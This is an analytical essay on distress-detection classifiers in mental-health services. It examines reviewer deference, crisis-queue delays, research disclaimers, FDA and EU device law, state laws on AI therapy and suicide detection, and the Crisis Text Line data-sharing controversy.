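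Deference is the opposite problem, in which reviewers trust the software too much. Crowdworkers in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues readily adopted a language model's suggested labels. Supportiv's moderators rejected 54% of its flags, but they may still have been less watchful in chats without a flag.

Vasey and colleagues discussed how users adjust their trust in a system as they gain experience with it, and how that trust affects their decisions. They left trust out of the DECIDE-AI guideline because researchers have no commonly accepted way to measure it, but they do ask teams to report how often users agree with the system and whether users change their minds. Agreement alone doesn't show whether reviewers are deferring to the software, because a careful reviewer would also agree with an accurate classifier most of the time. A better test is to have reviewers record their own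 judgement of some chats before they see whether the software flagged them.

### The cost of delay

Review takes time, and a person in crisis can come to harm while waiting. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a report that the US national lifeline could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts in 2020. They also report that Crisis Text Line's software cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. A quarter of these texters waited more than 35 minutes before the change and more than 11 minutes after it. If two clinicians had to approve every flag before a texter moved up the queue, much of this improvement could disappear.

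A service can match the amount of review to the action. It can move someone up a queue or ask a direct question immediately, but a person should read the conversation before the service contacts a parent or the police. A trained reviewer who is already on duty may need only a few minutes to do this.

The same argument applies to silent trials. If Cerebral had run its detector silently for the whole trial month, staff would have handled more than 500 crises under the old, much slower system. An overstretched service therefore has good reason to keep a silent trial short. It could then use the classifier only to rank messages that staff will read anyway, and wait for the results before letting a flag trigger anything more serious.

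## Research prototypes, diagnostic claims and the law

Vu and colleagues say that experts must review VISHC, their classifier of defence levels, before any real-world use, and that nobody may use it as a diagnostic tool. The *Overview of the PsyDefDetect Shared Task at BioNLP 2026* limits the contest's data and models to research and rules out using them for clinical, legal or employment decisions about individuals. In *StageWell*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe their work on Chinese support dialogues as "explicitly non-clinical" and not meant for diagnosis, treatment or crises.

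These disclaimers help readers who want to know what the evidence supports. But all three teams have published code or data, and the disclaimers can't stop somebody from using that material in a clinic. Whether the law can stop that use depends mainly on what the person claims the software is for.

### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer warns later users and makes it harder for a company to argue that it didn't know the limits. It also helps show a regulator that the researchers weren't offering a diagnostic product. But people can still download and use VISHC's code without showing that a clinician has reviewed it, and Vu and colleagues don't specify who should do the review or what would count as passing.

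A licence can do more than a disclaimer because the owner of the data can enforce it. PsyDefDetect's organisers distribute only their labels, dialogue identifiers and code, so users must get the ESConv chats separately and follow ESConv's non-commercial licence. A company that sold a classifier trained on those chats might be breaking that licence. But the licence doesn't restrict diagnosis, so a charity that gave away a diagnostic app might comply with it while ignoring the disclaimer.

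Calling a system non-clinical doesn't control who uses it. The StageWell team filtered risky conversations out of its source material and tried its chatbot on 28 secondary-school students with everyday distress. Their average self-rated state rose from 3.24 to 3.48 after one session, but there was no comparison group, and the team rightly treats the trial as a test of usability rather than effectiveness. In a separate test of the same model, an automated judge found a critical failure, such as a safety risk or an overstepped role, in about four of 120 dialogues. A student who seems to have everyday worries may be hiding something worse, and labelling the system non-clinical wouldn't protect that student from such a failure.

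### How a prototype becomes a product

Suppose a graduate student downloads VISHC's code, trains the classifier and posts it online. A start-up builds it into a journalling app that shows users a chart of their "coping style" without mentioning any disorder. A therapist whose client uses the app starts checking the chart before each session. The start-up learns that therapists like the chart and adds "track your clients' depression" to its website.

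The classifier hasn't changed, and no one in the chain made a big decision. But the therapist now relies on labels that matched the human annotators' on only 58% of test messages, and has probably never seen the paper's disclaimer.

The research papers encourage some of this drift. Vu and colleagues call the automatic classification of defences "clinically valuable" in their abstract. The contest's organisers propose using predicted defence levels to shape a chatbot's replies, as a step towards "clinically informed dialogue systems". This is a proposal for future research, not clinical advice, but a chatbot that changes its reply because a classifier has detected denial is already treating the label as true of that person.

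### Intended use in US law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the people responsible for it intend it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The type of algorithm does not determine whether software meets this definition. According to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a developer's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all show the intended use.

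A disclaimer is therefore only one piece of evidence. If an app showed "not a diagnostic tool" under a score for major depression, and its maker advertised the app to psychiatrists, the FDA would have good reason to give the disclaimer little weight.

The FDA also uses "diagnostic" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. In its summary, the agency applies the term to any mental-health device that contributes to the assessment, evaluation, monitoring or diagnosis of a patient. The table applies these definitions to one hypothetical distress classifier. The answers are interpretations, not FDA rulings.

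| Use of the same classifier | Probable status in the US |
|---|---|
| Labelling a public dataset for a research paper | Not a device |
| Showing users a weekly stress score, with no mention of disease | Wellness product |
| Telling users that they may have major depression | Device |
| Tracking the depression of a therapist's patient | Device |
| Deciding which chats a helpline's volunteers answer first | Unclear |

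The helpline is hard to classify because being in crisis isn't itself a psychiatric diagnosis and the volunteers aren't clinicians. But the FDA's summary includes products that address a psychiatric condition by increasing a patient's access to mental-health professionals. Cerebral's detector, which passes patients' messages to crisis specialists, seems closer to that description than a volunteer helpline's queue does.

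Most consumer apps rely on the wellness category. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) guidance, revised in January, allows claims to help manage stress but not claims to help treat an anxiety disorder. A wellness product may suggest that seeing a professional could help if it doesn't name a disease, describe the result as abnormal, give a clinical threshold or issue continuing alerts to manage a disease. The FDA set out these conditions in a passage mainly about sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure, so it is less certain how they apply to text.

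If the FDA's rules do apply, they give developers a reason to keep messages vague. "You may want to talk to a professional" could keep an app in the wellness category, while "your answers resemble those of people with severe depression" could make it a device. The second message might do more to persuade someone to get help, but it also does more harm if it is wrong, so the FDA has a reason to demand better evidence for it.

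Wellness products must also be low risk. The guidance excludes products that pierce the skin, implanted products, and any technology that may endanger people unless specific controls are applied. The last exclusion is broad enough to include a chatbot that mishandles a crisis, but its examples are physical hazards such as lasers and electrical stimulation.

### The FDA's position in late 2026

By November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health. It had also authorised fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices, which did not use AI. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker on a mental-health app's website, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition among them.

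On 6 November 2025, a committee of outside experts advised the FDA on generative AI in mental-health devices. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The agency then asked about versions that were available without a prescription, that diagnosed depression on their own, or that treated children.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that members were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first and look for other causes, such as substance use or a metabolic condition. A program that reads only chat can't do that examination. The committee also asked for statistical analyses that account for false negatives, and for long, independent trials of versions that work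 without a clinician.

The members were most worried about children. Law360 reports that they sat in silence when FDA staff raised a chatbot for depressed children, until the chair, Ami Bhatt, said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say." They also warned against the kind of drift that could affect VISHC, saying that developers should keep a product's function from departing from its intended use and that the FDA should keep wellness and medical care distinct to avoid "scope creep".

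Moen writes that the FDA took no public action after this meeting, but that is wrong. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, isn't guidance and doesn't change any policy. Patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

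The paper includes questions about a framework for judging risk on two scales. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes these as how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The framework suits distress detection well. Software that called the police by itself would rank high on both scales, while software that reorders a queue in which volunteers still answer everyone would rank fairly low on independence, though a long wait could still hurt someone.

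The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). For a distress detector, this would be safe only if the monitoring counted missed cases.

VISHC might fall outside these discussions because the classifier only outputs a label, although its developers used a generative model to write training text. It would still meet the ordinary definition of a device if somebody sold it for diagnosis.

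### European rules and Limbic Access

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose, as shown by the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Its list of medical purposes includes monitoring, prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis. A company that sold software to predict depressive relapse therefore couldn't avoid the regulation by saying the software doesn't diagnose.

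The regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A tool that helped clinicians decide whether a suicidal patient could go home might therefore belong in the highest class, even if its algorithm were a simple logistic regression. An outside body must assess products in all three classes.

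In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies rules derived from earlier EU directives. These also depend on intended purpose, but they leave more software in class I, where manufacturers mostly certify their own products. In its 2025 guidance on digital mental-health technology, the MHRA considers how much the software does as well as what it is for. An app that only displays general information is less likely to be a device than one that analyses a person's answers.

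Developers can go beyond publishing a prototype and have a product certified as a medical device. Limbic did this with Limbic Access, a chatbot that people use to refer themselves to NHS talking-therapy services in England. The chatbot collects their symptoms and answers to standard questionnaires, and gives clinicians information to prepare for the patient's assessment. Its UK class IIa certificate required an outside assessment of the product.

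The evidence on the self-referral chatbot comes from services that treat patients. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (Habicht and colleagues, 2024) used data on about 129,400 patients from 28 services. Referrals rose by 15% in services that adopted the chatbot and by 6% in matched services that didn't, with larger gains among some minority groups. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments* (Rollwage and colleagues, 2023) reported shorter assessments, shorter waits and better recovery rates in services that used the chatbot.

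Both studies were observational, and many of the researchers worked for Limbic. Services that chose to adopt the chatbot may also have been making other improvements. Even so, these studies measured what happened to patients, which no study of VISHC or PsyDefConv has done.

Limbic's results don't show that software can diagnose people from support chats. The chatbot asks set questions of people who have come for an assessment, and a clinician then speaks to them. A classifier applied to an unstructured chat has less information and often no clinician to correct it.

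### Laws on detecting emotions and suicidal thoughts

Some laws regulate the detection of mental states whether or not the software is a medical device. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, aims to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. Licensed professionals must give patients written notice and get their consent before using AI to support therapy, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). They may not use AI to "detect emotions or mental states". The maximum fine is $10,000, according to the National Law Review.

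As worded, the Act is stricter on detection than on treatment. A professional may use AI to draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, but the ban on detecting mental states has no such exception. Read literally, the ban would prevent a therapist from using a classifier to find worrying messages, even if the therapist then read them in full. A court might read it more narrowly. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a filter run by the therapist's employer, or a program that only searches for phrases such as "want to die".

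Peer support is exempt as long as it doesn't claim to be therapy. A moderator with no clinical qualification could therefore use a detector that a licensed therapist could not. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to regulate therapy but not community support, but the people it allows to use the software are less able to recognise its mistakes.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to have a protocol for referring them to a crisis service. The law defines companion chatbots as those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made and describe their protocols. New York has had a similar duty to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts since November 2025.

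The California duty applies when users express suicidal thoughts, which is what classifiers detect best. But the referral count is a poor measure of a detector's accuracy. Suppose two operators each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts. One operator's detector finds 900 of them and raises 100 false alarms, while the other's finds 500 and raises 500 false alarms. Both operators would report 1,000 referrals.

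SB 243 also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, which could push operators to test their detectors properly. But users injured by a violation can sue, and an operator that fears a lawsuit has good reason to refer too many people to helplines, because an unnecessary referral is unlikely to cause a comparable injury.

The EU's AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools, and classifies much of the rest as high-risk. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images. The words of a message aren't biometric data, so a classifier that uses only text falls outside the definition. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines make the same distinction, but treat a person's typing pattern as biometric. Adding keystroke timing to a distress classifier could therefore bring it within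 the rules.

Text classifiers may still fall under the Act's high-risk categories. One category covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so an employer that scanned staff messages for distress might be running a high-risk system. Another covers software that classifies emergency calls or triages patients in emergency healthcare, which might include a crisis line's queue software, depending on whether its chats count as emergency calls. An AI medical device that needs an outside assessment is also high-risk.

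### Crisis Text Line and Loris

None of these rules settles what a service may do with the chats after detection. In 2018, the charity Crisis Text Line helped launch Loris, which sold software for customer-service conversations. The charity held a stake in Loris and gave it data from crisis chats, with names and other identifying details removed. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022. After a few days of public criticism, Crisis Text Line stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete it.

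Crisis Text Line argued in its defence that the data were anonymous and that texters had been able to read its terms of service before they began. Removing names lowers the risk that anybody will recognise a texter, but some people would object to a company using their crisis conversations to improve customer service even if nobody could identify them.

The second point is weaker. Someone who is thinking about suicide is poorly placed to study legal terms, and may feel they have to agree to get help. Even if the consent was legally valid, it is poor evidence that texters understood and accepted this use.

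Developers of distress classifiers face a milder form of the consent problem. Vu and colleagues justify their use of ESConv and PsyDefConv partly by the informed consent behind those datasets, although that consent didn't cover psychodynamic analysis. A service could ask for separate permission once the crisis has passed, naming the purpose and whether a company will profit. The service would get fewer chats, and people who had a bad experience might refuse more often. That would weaken the data, but a scandal that made people afraid to text a crisis line could do far more harm.

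### The case for and against strict rules

One argument for strict rules is that disclaimers offer weak protection. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA's committee that wellness tools and mental-health devices overlap, and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) also reports that she doubted patients who avoid therapy would heed warnings. If she is right, a developer can't make a dangerous product safe by stating who should use it. Zuckerman wanted randomised trials before authorisation.

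Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen added that authorisation can itself cause harm, because companies may use it to defend themselves when injured customers seek compensation. This is a reason to demand strong evidence before approval, since approval based on weak evidence could leave users worse off than no approval.

Developers answered that the rules are already slow and expensive. The head of CooperSoft, a small software company, asked the FDA for clearer evidence requirements and lower fees. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that well-designed wellness products are low risk and that existing safeguards are enough. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. All of them have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the rules do cause delays and expense.

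By a rough calculation, a developer needs around 384 true cases to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within three percentage points. If crises make up 0.5% of messages, about the rate Cerebral saw, the developer would have to label some 77,000 randomly sampled messages to find that many. At one minute each, that is about 1,280 hours of work before anyone has tested a second language or age group. Sampling more heavily from high-scoring messages would reduce the work, but a small charity might still abandon the effort.

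Banning a system like Cerebral's outright would protect patients from false alarms, but it would also return them to waits of several hours, which could lead to deaths.

The better argument for strict rules is therefore based on what happens after a flag. Rules could require more evidence for a flag that enters a medical record or sends police to the user than for one that only moves a message up a queue. The Illinois ban does not distinguish between these uses because it applies to detection itself.
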